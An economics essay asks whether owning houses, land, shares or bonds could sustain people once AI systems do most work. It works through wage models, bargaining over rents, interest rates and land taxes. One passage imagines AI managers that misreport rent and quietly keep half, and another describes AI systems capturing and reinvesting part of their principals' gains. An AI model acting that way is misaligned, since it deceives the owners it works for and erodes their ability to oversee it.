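# Can property rights give humans a bargaining position in an economy run mostly by AI systems?

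## What owning property would have to do for people whose work earns little

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson asked his students what sort of robots they would like to live among. Most wanted feeble ones, low in status and easy to kill. Hanson thought this was a bad choice and compared it to choosing a country to move to. Someone who still has to earn a living looks for a place where people value her skills, sell what she wants cheaply, and don't harm her or take her belongings. A retiree wants the same things, except that she no longer needs people to value her skills. Hanson argued that once robots are vastly more capable than people, everyone is in the retiree's position. People then have little work to offer and mostly need the robots to respect their property, which he thought likely if robots and people lived under the same law. Their savings should then buy them a pleasant, if marginal,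 place in a very rich world.

A property right is a claim to use a thing, exclude others from it, earn from it and sell it. The claim is worth something only as long as others enforce or respect it. Hanson's future humans would be rentiers, people who live on income from property rather than work. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he argued that because interest rates have long been high and typical wages are now far above subsistence, a family that saves modestly today could support many descendants, provided that its property rights stay secure. He allowed that war and theft could still prevent this.

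The comparison with retirement makes the humans' position look better than it is. A retiree abroad usually draws a pension funded by another economy, and she can go home if she dislikes the new country. Hanson's humans have no other economy to draw on or return to. Their income has to come from the robots they live among, so their assets must be worth something to those robots or to somebody who trades with them. The comparison also leaves out people with no savings.

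In the scenario considered here, AI systems, with robots for physical tasks, outcompete people in nearly every kind of work, including running firms, so most people could not live on what their work would earn. The economy of late 2026 is far from that. Unemployment in the United States was 4.0% in November, according to Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026). But AI systems are quickly getting better at work that can be done entirely at a computer. In the Remote Labor Index, a test built from 240 real freelance jobs of this kind, the best system completed 41.3% to a professional standard in November 2026, up from 2.5% in October 2025, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026).

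### Income from work and income from property

People can earn income by selling their work or by owning things that others pay to use. Rent, in the broad sense used here, is income from letting others use an asset, such as a house or a field. Economists use "capital" to mean productive assets other than human labour, such as machines, buildings, computers and robots. The capital share is the part of total income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers.

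In the United States, income has been shifting from workers to owners for decades. Workers' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, down from a peak of about 58% in 1970, according to the Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half. The official labour share, a different measure, was 52.8% in the second quarter, also its lowest level, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026).

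These numbers don't prove that the scenario has begun. The decline sped up in the 2000s, and economists blame cheap computing, globalisation, the rise of a few very large firms and weaker unions. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, also dates the recent productivity gains to before AI. Loukas Karabarbounis of the University of Minnesota thinks AI may already be contributing, because some of the tasks it can perform used to go to highly paid workers. The figures also miss some pay, because partners in law firms and hedge funds often take theirs as business profits, and the Commerce Department counts it that way. Still, the figures illustrate that a country can grow richer while its workers' share of income shrinks, and that a larger capital share helps only the people who own some capital.

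A person who is worse than a machine at everything can still gain by trading with it. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it is their standard reply to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to sell but their assets. The principle is correct, but it helps much less than people hope.

Suppose that an AI system can draft 100 contracts or survey 20 houses in an hour, while Joan can draft one contract or survey one house. The machine is better at both, but Joan has the comparative advantage in surveys, because the machine gives up five contracts for each house it surveys and she gives up only one. If machine time is worth 10 dollars an hour, a contract costs 10 cents by machine and a survey costs 50 cents. A firm that pays Joan 30 cents for a survey frees three minutes of machine time worth 50 cents, so it gains 20 cents. Joan earns three times what she would from an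 hour of drafting. Both sides gain from the trade, but Joan cannot live on her earnings if food and shelter cost her 5 dollars for every hour she can work.

Joan could live on her wage if machine time were worth more. If an hour of it is worth 1,000 dollars, a contract costs 10 dollars by machine and a survey costs 50, so her hourly wage lies somewhere between 10 and 50 dollars. The pattern of comparative advantage is the same as before, and it determines which job she will do. Whether she can live on the wage depends on what machine time is worth compared with food.

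Noah Smith, an economics writer, is the best-known optimist about human wages in an AI economy. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2026), he grants that AI may become better than people at every task. He argues that people could still have well-paid jobs, because AI needs computing power, which is always limited, and people do not. In his example, a unit of computing can produce 1,000 dollars of value as a doctor or 2,000 dollars as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces 200 dollars in the same hour. Using the computing to see a patient would give up 2,000 dollars of engineering for 1,000 dollars of medicine, so the human doctor sees the patient. Smith also answers the objection that computing will become very cheap. He replies that abundance makes society richer and that a richer society bids more for the best uses of AI, so the cost of diverting AI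 to lesser uses stays high. He calls this outcome a possibility, not a guarantee.

The opposing case comes from Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means technology that can replace human workers in every task. Barnett works with a textbook production function. With exponents chosen here for easy arithmetic, it reads

Y = A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1

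where Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital and W is land. An AI system that can do any human job counts as labour. In a competitive market a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which in this formula is 0.6 × Y/L. Now multiply labour and capital by 1,024 each and leave land and technology as they were. Output rises 512-fold and the wage falls by half. Nobody made a mistake and no trade stopped being beneficial. There is simply a great deal more labour on the same land.

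Better technology would raise wages, and Barnett thinks it could keep them steady or rising for many years after AGI arrives, but he doubts it can do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When improvement slows, the scarcity of land and energy pushes wages down. In an economy of humans only, wages could not stay below subsistence, because workers would starve until the survivors were scarce enough to earn more. AI systems remove that floor, since the lowest wage then depends on what it costs to power a machine. Barnett guesses there is a one-in-three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. These odds are his own judgement, though the model does support his argument that wages would eventually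 fall.

The two writers disagree less than their titles suggest. Smith agrees that his argument fails if AI can turn energy and land into more AI without limit, because people need energy and land too. He now favours some legal restriction on data centres' use of both. The two still disagree about how soon, if ever, computing will stop being the scarce resource.

A smaller difficulty could end the trade altogether. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Daniel Filan pointed out that an AI system has to explain a job to a person before the person can do it, and that explaining it may cost more than the job is worth. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, agreed. In Joan's case, when machine time costs 10 dollars an hour, the firm gains 20 cents from each survey, which is the price of 72 seconds of machine time. If briefing Joan and checking her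 work take the machine longer than that, the firm will do the survey itself.

*On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the general point with horses. People still keep some, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car, and no law of economics guaranteed every horse a job. Smith also discusses horses and notes that they declined because of competition for urban land and for the human time needed to look after them.

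However, if horses had legally owned the land under their stables, the arrival of the car might have made some of them rich. Barnett argues that people could likewise live well on dividends, welfare or charity even if their wages collapsed. Of these, only dividends come from owning something. The production function also shows why ownership might pay when work does not. If land, like labour, earns what one more unit of it would add, then the 1,024-fold expansion that halved the wage raised the rent on an average acre 512-fold. An owner also needs no briefing or training, because she only has to let others use her property.

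### What a buyer will pay

A particular owner still may not do well. The average acre in the model earns a high rent because every acre is equally useful and nobody can do without land. Real owners have to negotiate over a particular asset, and the price depends on what each side could do if they don't agree.

Suppose an AI-run firm wants to rent a plot of land for a year. It would earn 100 there before rent, or 90 on its next-best plot after rent. If the owner makes no deal with the firm, she will let a neighbour keep sheep on the land for 2. These are their outside options, the best each can do without a deal. The firm will pay at most 10, because a higher rent would leave it with less than 90, and the owner will accept no less than 2. Any rent between 2 and 10 leaves both better off than no deal. If they split the gain of 8 equally, the rent is 6. The owner then gets 4 more than the neighbour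 would pay, and the firm keeps 94, which is 4 more than it would earn on the other plot.

The two sides need not split the gains from a deal equally. A party that can wait, or that knows more about the other side, may move the price in its favour. But each side's outside options, meaning what it can do without a deal, set the range within which the price can move. These options are the larger part of a party's bargaining position, which is how good a deal it can get given both sides' options and what it can withhold.

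The most the firm will pay for the owner's plot is the difference between what it would earn there and what it would earn on the next-best plot, however rich the firm is. If it would earn 1,000,000 on her plot and 999,990 on the next-best one, it will pay no more than 10. If it would earn 100 on her plot and only 40 anywhere else, it will pay up to 60, and an equal split gives her 31. So an economy can become thousands of times richer without raising the rent on a plot that has a good substitute. This is the main reason to distrust the argument that owners must do well because the economy is getting richer.

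A buyer will pay an asset's owner no more than the cost of its cheapest alternative, which may be to use another asset, build a substitute, or take the asset without paying. Using the next-best plot costs our firm 10 in lost earnings. It might instead get the same space by stacking its machines higher on land it already has, at a cost of 7. Or it might seize the plot, at a total cost of 3 in fines, guards and customers lost to bad publicity. If all three options were available, the firm would pay the owner at most 3.

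| The firm's cheapest alternative | Most the firm will pay | Least the owner will accept | Price at an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the next-best plot | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Build a substitute | 7 | 2 | 4.50 |
| Take the plot unpaid | 3 | 0 | 1.50 |

Seizure does more damage than the other two because it moves both ends of the range. If the firm builds upwards, the owner still has her land and her neighbour's sheep. If the firm takes the land, she has neither, so she would rather accept 1.50 than hold out, even though the sheep alone used to bring her 2. Lawyers call it expropriation when someone takes property without paying the owner its value. As the last row shows, the owner can lose most of the value without any seizure if she believes that seizure would cost the firm little.

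### Who owns the AI systems

So far "the firm" has been a single party with no owner. Who that party is, and who keeps the 94, depends on the legal standing of the AI systems. There are three arrangements to distinguish.

Humans may own the AI systems, as they do under current law. Salib told Filan that an AI company could legally empty a digital wallet that one of its systems was using, because the coins already belong to the company. Smith's argument also assumes human ownership. He supposes that all the profits from AI flow to people, though he worries that they may flow to very few of them. When the firm bargains over the plot, its human owners are dealing with the plot's human owner through their AI systems. The 94 goes to the firm's shareholders, and a person with neither a plot nor a share gets nothing from the deal.

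AI systems might own property themselves. Salib and Goldstein (2026), writing in the Virginia Law Review, propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits, much as corporations do, to lower the risk of a catastrophic conflict between AI systems and people. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, also wants to bring AI systems under existing property law. Under this arrangement, a system could save some of the 94 and later bid for the plot itself. People who own shares in AI companies would give something up. Salib accepts that a company could no longer direct all of a system's time or switch it off at will. He mentioned one possible compromise, in which a system would owe its makers perhaps 15% or 20% of its revenue until their investors had earned a hundredfold return.

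AI systems might also run everything while legally owning nothing. Humans would hold every title, but AI systems would manage the firms, negotiate the leases, keep the accounts and advise the owners on whether to sign. This would look like human ownership on paper, and it could happen without a vote in any legislature if owners kept delegating decisions until they could no longer check them. Taking an asset without paying for it might then not look like theft. For example, a manager who reports half the rent and keeps the other half has in effect taken half the plot. Rules about who may legally hold a title therefore don't settle who decides what happens to the asset.

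### Four owners

General claims about "human property" obscure large differences between kinds of assets. Four hypothetical people illustrate these differences. Each lives in the United States, has 400,000 dollars in a single asset, has no other savings, and earns almost nothing from work.

The homeowner has a house in an ordinary town. Living in it saves her rent but brings in no cash. To get money from it, she has to take in a lodger, let the whole house or sell it. The people who might want to live there are mostly people like her, who may also have lost their wages.

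The landowner leases grazing land to a rancher. Unlike the house, the land might interest a firm that doesn't need housing but wants space for solar panels or machines. That firm can also consider many other fields.

The shareholder owns part of a broad share fund, which holds small stakes in many listed companies. She receives dividends and can sell part of her holding whenever she likes, and she does not deal with any of the companies herself. Some of them may build AI systems or sell to companies that do, and AI-run competitors may put others out of business.

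The bondholder has lent the government his 400,000 dollars for 30 years at 4%. He receives 16,000 dollars a year and gets the 400,000 back at the end. He never has to find a tenant or haggle over a price, because the terms are fixed, but they are fixed in dollars. With inflation near 4%, the rate Carbonaro gives for late 2026, the interest only just makes up for rising prices. If he spends the 16,000 on living expenses, then after one year the 400,000 he is owed will buy what about 385,000 buys today.

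## Estimate what the asset will be worth to an AI-run economy

Each of the four owners holds an asset worth $400,000 today. These prices come from an economy in which most people live on wages and want a home near their work. An economy run by AI systems would need other things, so a house and a field that now sell for the same amount could later sell for very different amounts.

The estimates below assume that the owner keeps her title and collects what the asset earns. The blogger Zvi complains in *Dos Capital* that economists writing about AI and wealth tend to assume this without saying so. They also tend to assume that human governments still function and that people can invest sensibly among minds far more capable than theirs. These are large assumptions, but the safety of the title hardly matters if the asset would earn little anyway, so it makes sense to estimate the asset's value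 first.

### Why income moves to the owners of machines

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel, offers an explanation for why investors have not ended up with nearly all the world's income. Capital and labour were complements, meaning that each made the other more useful. A third hammer is of little use to somebody with two hands, and in the same way, when the rich built more machines, there were not enough workers to use them all. Each extra machine earned less, wages rose, and the capital share in rich countries stayed between 20% and 40%. Trammell and Patel therefore think the French economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he argued that wealth keeps concentrating unless wars, spendthrift heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it.

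A robot that needs no operator is a substitute for labour, and the thousandth robot can be nearly as useful as the first. Trammell and Patel therefore expect the share of income going to the owners of robots to rise towards 100%. They base this forecast on a change in what machines can do, not on a historical trend. A review they cite, which covers 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, found that capital has been a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States.

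Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reach a similar result with a production function in two levels. On the upper level, the economy combines physical capital with cognitive work, which here means the thinking that directs the machines:

Y = (α × K^θ + (1 − α) × S^θ)^(1/θ)

On the lower level, people and AI software supply the cognitive work:

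S = (β × H^ω + (1 − β) × AI^ω)^(1/ω)

Y is output. K is physical capital, including buildings, ordinary equipment, computers and robots. S is all cognitive work, H is the part that people do, and AI is the part that software does. The weights α and β lie between 0 and 1. The exponent θ is negative, which makes machines and cognitive work complements, because a robot and its instructions are each useless without the other. The exponent ω describes how well AI replaces human thinking. When ω is negative, AI is only a tool and people remain necessary. When ω is between 0 and 1, AI can do every essential task alone.

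If each input earns what it adds to output, the share of income going to physical capital is α × (K/Y)^θ. As an example of how the share changes, suppose θ is −1, ω is 1 and both weights are one half. Physical capital stays at 100 machines and human work at 200 units, while the work of AI software grows.

| Work by AI software | All cognitive work (S) | Output (Y) | Share to machines | Share to people | Share to AI software |
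|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 200 | 200 | 133 | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| 1,600 | 900 | 180 | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| 19,600 | 9,900 | 198 | 99% | 0.01% | 1% |

In this example, a hundred machines can never produce more than 200 units of output, however good their instructions are. Once instructions are plentiful, producing more requires more machines, so nearly all the income goes to the machines' owners. The share going to AI software rises at first and then shrinks, because software is easy to copy and hardware is not. Growiec and colleagues expect the same temporary rise in the real economy. If some essential tasks still needed people, human thinking would stay scarce and workers would keep a share of income.

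A class of assets can earn nearly all income without making each owner rich. In the example, the yearly rent on one machine rises from 0.50 to 1.96. If owners respond by building machines until there are 9,900, one for each unit of cognitive work, output rises to 9,900, the machines' share returns to 50% and each machine earns 0.50 again. So the share approaches 100% only if cognitive work keeps outgrowing the stock of machines. Growiec and colleagues are not entirely consistent here, since they also assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run, which would hold the share below 100%.

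In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) makes a related objection to Trammell and Patel. He accepts that the capital share might climb from 30% to 70% if machines replace workers easily. He argues that it can approach 100% only if human work becomes worthless in every task, or if capital grows without limit until it dwarfs whatever wages remain. Investors add machines only while the next one earns enough to cover wear, obsolescence and their own impatience. Albrecht puts wear and obsolescence at about 30% a year for the best AI hardware and impatience at 3%, so the next machine must earn about 33% of its cost every year, however many machines already exist. If a shortage of land or energy pushed the return below that, investors would stop adding to the stock and workers would keep some share of income.

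The objection is sound, but it mostly applies to the very long run. Capital could multiply many times before the return fell that far, and a share above zero may be too little to live on, as with Joan's 30 cents an hour. The dispute still matters a good deal to the homeowner. Plenty of people can pay rent for a house in an ordinary town if workers keep 30% of a much larger economy. If workers keep almost nothing, only people who own assets themselves will be able to rent from her.

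The production function above omits land, which Albrecht mentions, and energy. Robots can build more robots and chip factories, so hardware may not stay scarce, but they cannot make more land. Trammell and Patel presume that natural resources will take close to 100% of income if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world, though they think this may be a long way off. The most profitable asset may therefore change from machines to land and energy as the economy grows, so an owner who never sells could hold the best asset in one period but not in the next.

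### What keeps each asset scarce

Asset types differ in which alternative caps their price and in how fast their supply can grow.

| Asset | What keeps it scarce | How fast the supply can grow | What caps its price |
|---|---|---|---|
| House in an ordinary town | Building costs and nearness to other people | Months, perhaps less with robot builders | Cost of a new house on a similar plot |
| Farmland | A nearly fixed area | Hardly at all | Cost of using the next-best field or building upwards |
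| Energy and minerals | Limited deposits and generating sites | Years for a new mine or power station | Cost of the next source, or of recycling |
| Computing equipment | Limited factory capacity | Months to years | Cost of a newer chip that does the same work |
| Company shares | Whatever the firm has that rivals lack | As fast as rivals can copy it | Cost of building a rival firm |
| Government bonds | The government's restraint in borrowing | At once | What the same money earns elsewhere |
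| Cash | The central bank's restraint | At once | Its face value |

The house looks like the worst of these assets, and it is the one people with modest savings tend to own. Trammell and Patel report that real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. A cheap house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. Most of its price reflects either the building, which wears out, or its nearness to other people, which matters less when few of them have jobs to go to. Robot builders would lower the price further. If they could build an equivalent house for $60,000, nobody would pay more than that for the old building, whatever the land cost.

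Trammell and Patel compare a house with pasture to show how little of the house's price comes from the land itself. They put the median American house at 411,000 dollars and an acre of Montana pasture at about 920, so the price of one house would buy over 400 acres. At that rate, our landowner has about 435 acres. The comparison shows that bare land is cheap, but not that her land will become expensive. Trammell and Patel expect that robot factories, which need no local workers, could go to the emptiest parts of the world. This would bring new bidders to Montana, but they could choose among many ranches.

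It is easier to estimate how much landowners might earn as a group. Trammell and Patel say about 5% of world income goes to natural resources, a figure they take from Eden and Kuruc's *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (2024). Eden and Kuruc added up the income from fuels and minerals in the ground, timber, cropland and pasture, and found that it came to less than 5% of world income, and about 3% in 2019, with no trend since 1970. They left out urban land, such as the plot under our homeowner's house, because its value comes from buildings and people, and because people can make more of it by expanding towns.

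If natural resources keep a steady share of income, however small, their owners' combined income grows as fast as the economy, as land rent did in Barnett's production function. Over the half century that Eden and Kuruc studied, the resource share stayed flat even though the world's population doubled and its stock of machines and buildings grew faster still, while the use of natural resources grew much more slowly. In their production function, an exponent ρ determines how the share changes when the other inputs outgrow natural resources. If ρ is zero, the share never changes, and the flat record suggests a value near zero. The share might also rise. If ρ is negative, resources complement the other inputs and their share grows as they become relatively scarcer.

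Small differences in ρ, which matter little in an ordinary century, matter a great deal if growth is explosive. If resources start with 3% of income and stay fixed while labour and machines grow 1,000-fold, their share remains 3% when ρ is zero, but rises to about 6% when ρ is −0.1 and 49% when ρ is −0.5. Eden and Kuruc draw their conclusions only for populations near those of the past. A few billion extra AI workers would put the economy well outside that range, so the flat historical record is weak evidence that land will stay cheap.

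Energy may go through a similar change. Trammell and Patel note that American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there, so fuel owners already have something to sell to AI companies. But the price of oil cannot stay far above the cost of getting the same energy from another source, and robots could build solar panels cheaply while empty land is cheap. An oil well could then lose value even as total energy use soared. Minerals are different because they can be reused, as when lithium is recovered from a worn-out battery. Eden and Kuruc treat such minerals as similar to land because everything worth extracting eventually ends up in use. Mine owners then have to compete with recycled minerals.

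Computing equipment has the opposite problem to pasture. AI firms certainly want it, but it does not last. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the chips used to run AI lose 30% of their value each year. Suppose an investor buys 400,000 dollars' worth of these chips. The chips lose 120,000 dollars in value in the first year, so she must rent them out for 132,000 to earn even 3%. If she spends all the rent each year, her chips are worth only 67,000 after five years. The owners of computers could receive most of the income in the economy and still have to spend most of it on new computers.

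Shares in companies avoid some of this trouble, because a firm can replace its chips, buy land or change its business without any decision by the shareholder. Trammell and Patel are confident that dividends from a broad share fund will rise. But the fund owns today's listed firms, and new firms built around AI may take their customers. The makers of a new technology also don't usually keep most of the gains. Trammell and Patel note that railways mainly enriched people who had goods to move. In Growiec's model, the share of income going to firms that sell only AI software eventually falls unless they can keep competitors out. Growiec and colleagues think that AI markets favour a few very large firms, so some might manage this, and the owner of a broad fund doesn't have to guess which ones.

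### Higher interest rates and fixed claims

The bondholder has the safest income of the four, but his asset is the one a boom would most predictably damage. If anyone can invest in robots that return 20% a year, nobody will pay full price for a bond that pays 4%. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates in a fully automated economy to be "many times higher than 5%", so 20% is a reasonable rate to consider.

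The price of his bond is the sum that would produce the same payments if a buyer invested it at the going rate r:

Price = 16,000/(1 + r) + 16,000/(1 + r)^2 + … + 16,000/(1 + r)^30 + 400,000/(1 + r)^30

At 4% the price is 400,000 dollars. At 10% it is about 174,000, and at 20% about 81,000. Nearly 80,000 of that last figure comes from the interest payments. The 400,000 due in 30 years adds less than 1,700, because 1,700 dollars growing at 20% a year would reach about 400,000 by then.

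A shorter boom would still hurt him. In Albrecht's model, investors keep building until the return, after wear and obsolescence, falls back to the minimum they will accept for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3% to 5%. If the rate is 20% for ten years and then returns to 4%, the bond is worth about $132,000 at the start of the boom.

If the bondholder never sells, he still receives every dollar the government promised, but he misses the higher income he could have had instead. Someone holding 400,000 in cash when rates jumped could lend it at 20% and collect 80,000 a year, five times what the bondholder gets. But cash is a poor thing to hold for long, because with inflation at 4% it loses half its purchasing power in about 18 years.

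The same arithmetic applies to any income that does not grow. Suppose the homeowner saves 20,000 dollars a year in rent, or 5% of her house's price, by living in it. If rents stayed the same and buyers wanted a 20% annual return, they would pay only 100,000 dollars for the house. She could still live there, but selling it would no longer pay for ten years in a nursing home.

Shares can also lose value in a boom, even as the companies prosper. Suppose a fund pays 8,000 dollars a year in dividends, which investors expect to grow by 4% a year. If they want a return of 6%, the fund is worth 8,000/(0.06 − 0.04), or 400,000 dollars. If AI then doubles the dividend to 16,000 and raises its expected growth to 12%, but the return investors want rises to 20%, the fund is worth 16,000/(0.20 − 0.12), or 200,000. This is one way that prices could fall while dividends rise, a possibility Trammell and Patel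 mention. A shareholder who lives on dividends would have twice the income in dollars, but one who had planned to sell everything would get half as much.

### What the income will buy

The bondholder could live well on 16,000 dollars a year if everything he needed became cheap. AI systems and robots should make many things cheap, including clothes, furniture, medical advice and the labour in building a house. But they cannot make more land, and they need land and energy themselves. A field that feeds people could hold solar panels instead, and the power that heats a flat could run a data centre. Growiec and colleagues warn that a human economy and a parallel one run by AI could come into conflict over energy, land and minerals.

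Suppose the bondholder has 16,000 dollars a year and now spends 6,000 on manufactured goods and services and 10,000 on things that depend heavily on land and energy, such as rent, food and heating. If the price of the goods and services falls by 90%, they cost him 600 dollars. He can then still afford everything he buys today if the things that depend on land and energy cost 50% more, with 400 dollars to spare. If they triple in price, he needs 30,600 dollars a year, and even if the goods and services were free he would be 14,000 short.

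The homeowner is better protected here because she owns the housing she uses, so a rise in rents does not raise her costs. Her house may be the most useful thing she could own, even if it would sell for little. But it does not produce food or much electricity, and she needs cash for both.

Land values also depend on where new industry is built. If AI firms put most of it in space or on the high seas, as some people expect, they would bid less for land on Earth. Lower rents would help the bondholder, who pays rent, but leave the landowner with less income than hoped.

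### A land tax could take the house

High land prices could also cause a homeowner to lose her house through taxes. The American writer Henry George wanted to replace all taxes with a single tax equal to the full rental value of unimproved land, according to Asterisk's *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism*. If a government adopted such a tax and assessed each plot by its most productive use, a homeowner whose plot was best used for a data center would owe the same tax as a data center there.

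This could happen without anyone wishing the homeowner harm. A government that can no longer raise much from wages needs something else to tax, and economists of many persuasions like taxing land because owners cannot move it abroad or produce less of it in response. Its fixed supply, which might make land a good asset to own, is therefore also a reason to tax it. Growiec and colleagues list these advantages, and so do Trammell and Patel. Zvi favours taxing natural resources on Earth as an efficient way to raise money, although he doubts that it would do much about inequality.

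How badly the homeowner fares depends on the tax rate. Suppose an AI firm would pay $50,000 a year for her plot and would demolish the house. If investors want a 5% return and there is no tax, the plot is worth $1,000,000. With a yearly tax of 2% of its price, it is worth $50,000/(0.05 + 0.02), or about $714,000, and she owes about $14,300 a year. She may have to leave because she doesn't have the cash to pay the tax, but she leaves with more than her house is worth today. With George's tax, she owes the full $50,000 every year. The tax takes everything a buyer could earn from the plot, so it sells for nothing and she has to leave with nothing.

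A common reply is that people can pay the tax from assets that rise with the economy, such as shares, and this works for those who own enough of them. If shares pay out 5% a year, covering the 2% tax requires $286,000 of shares, and covering George's tax requires $1,000,000. Our homeowner has no shares. She could sell the house now and buy some, but then she would be a tenant, and her rent would rise whenever land became more expensive.

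The shares would also have to keep pace with land, which might mean growing faster than the economy. If natural resources went from 3% of income to 49%, as in the case with ρ at −0.5, the income from land and other resources would grow about 16 times as much as the economy. The share of income going to everything else would fall by nearly half. A fund whose companies owned a lot of land would keep up better than one full of software firms. The reply is therefore fair if the tax is moderate and the owner diversified early. It doesn't help much if the tax takes the full rental value, especially for people whose only savings are in their home.

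### Prices for the four owners

The table compares the four, assuming that the landowner gets $12,000 a year from the rancher, the shareholder gets $8,000 a year in dividends, and the other incomes are as above. If buyers want a 20% return, the asset will keep its price of $400,000 only if they expect its yearly income to grow indefinitely at the rate in the last column.

| Owner | Yearly income or saving now | Price at 20% if income never grows | Income growth needed to stay at 400,000 |
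|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner | 20,000 | 100,000 | 15% a year |
| Landowner | 12,000 | 60,000 | 17% a year |
| Shareholder | 8,000 | 40,000 | 18% a year |
| Bondholder | 16,000 | 81,000 | Impossible, because the payments are fixed |

Nothing grows at 18% forever, but a few decades of fast growth followed by lower interest rates could support the same price. The shareholder needs the fastest growth because today's share prices already depend on rising profits. She is also the most likely to get it, because most of the new income in this economy goes to firms and their machines.

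The homeowner needs less growth but is less likely to get any. Rents in her town would have to rise by 15% a year while the tenants were losing their wages. An AI firm that wanted her particular street could push up the price of her house, but the house seems more likely to be worth 100,000 dollars or less, though she could still live in it.

The landowner's case is the most uncertain. If only the rancher ever wants her fields, they are worth perhaps 60,000 dollars. If a solar company offered her a fixed rent of 184 dollars an acre, she would collect 80,000 dollars a year, and the land would again be worth 400,000 dollars even with interest at 20%. She is betting on a land shortage that may take decades to arrive, and until then she has to live on what the rancher pays.

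## Work out whether the owner's share lasts as the economy grows

Suppose the landowner's rent rises tenfold over a few decades while the economy grows a hundredfold. She is richer, but her share of total income is a tenth of what it was. Economists call this dilution. An owner's share of total wealth falls because other owners' wealth grows faster, even if she never loses money.

How much this matters depends on what she wants. Absolute wealth, meaning how much she can buy, pays for comfort. If robots will build a house for 60,000 dollars, she can buy one however much more her neighbours own. Relative wealth, meaning her share of the total, matters when she has to outbid somebody. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicts that things a growing population cannot make more of, such as land on Earth and genuine old artefacts, will become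 far more valuable. Influence also depends on relative wealth, since a lobbying budget of a million dollars achieves little against one of a billion.

The two kinds of wealth overlap, because richer bidders for land and energy could also drive up the price of her food and heating.

### How gains leak away from the original owners

Trammell and Patel expect nearly everything to end up with the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or with their heirs. One reader of their essay objected that the human share is more likely to fall to roughly zero, and cited an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge argues that even if the transition is peaceful and people own all the capital at the start, they would lose their dominant position if AI systems can earn money and keep it.

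One problem is that the best investments may barely exist yet. When land was the main form of wealth, there were hardly any factories to buy. An owner of the old kind of capital has to recognise the new kind and switch to it in time.

Millidge doubts that the owner can avoid guessing which firms will grow by buying a little of everything. A share fund mostly holds established firms, but in a boom most of the growth goes to new ones, and even today nobody can buy shares in every start-up in Silicon Valley. Some of the fastest-growing firms may also fund their growth from profits and never sell shares to outsiders.

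Even an owner with the right asset will not collect everything it earns. The AI-run firm that rented a plot for 6 would have paid up to 10, so it kept a gain of 4. To get the full 10, the owner would have needed to know the firm's business as well as the firm did. Millidge thinks feudal landlords came close to collecting the full value of their land, because they knew what a field would yield and their tenants had nowhere else to go. The landlords had no such knowledge of factories. If the AI system running the firm can keep the 4 for itself, it can invest the money and earn more.

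Small leaks then compound. If owners lose 1% of their share in each round of investment, they have half of it left after about 69 rounds. If they lose 5% each time, they are down to half after about 14. Millidge adds that fast growth makes the rounds shorter. If each round lasts a month instead of a year, 69 rounds take less than six years.

This arithmetic depends heavily on what the 1% is taken from. In the example of the plot, the leak came out of the gain from the deal, not out of the owner's land. If AI systems always receive a fraction q of the original owners' gains and reinvest everything they get, the original owners' share of total wealth is W^(−q) once that wealth has grown W-fold. The table shows this share after wealth has grown 1,000-fold.

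| Part of each gain that leaks | Original owners' share | How many times richer they are |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 933 |
| 5% | 71% | 708 |
| 50% | 3% | 32 |

Millidge is right that any leak eventually reduces the owners' share to nearly nothing, but this can take a very long time. With a 1% leak from gains, total wealth would have to grow about 10^30-fold before the share fell to half. His argument is much stronger if the leak is large, and he guesses that established owners capture less than half of the value created in today's economy. If they captured half, a 1,000-fold expansion would leave people with 3% of the world's wealth but make them 32 times richer, which fits his view that most people might live far better than now as their share shrank.

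The argument also depends on AI systems being able to own things. If people own all the AI systems, the 4 that the firm kept belongs to its shareholders, and the leak only moves wealth from some people to others. That could still ruin a particular landowner, but it would not reduce the share that humans hold as a group.

### What happened to Britain's landed families

Millidge's main evidence is the decline of the European aristocracy. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but within 100 to 200 years they were at best minor players. Britain is the clearest case, because its landowners lost their position without a revolution or a mass seizure of estates.

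Piketty estimates that farmland fell from more than half of Britain's wealth in 1700 to less than a tenth in 1910. Farm rents rose for most of that period, so landowners were getting richer, but their share of the wealth shrank because factories, railways, houses and foreign investments grew much faster. The history up to about 1870 therefore supports Millidge well.

English landowners then faced a different problem when their customers found a substitute for English farmland. From the 1870s, railways and steamships brought cheap grain from the American prairies, and by 1894 English wheat sold for less than half its price twenty years earlier. Farm rents fell by roughly a quarter on average, and by more in the wheat-growing counties.

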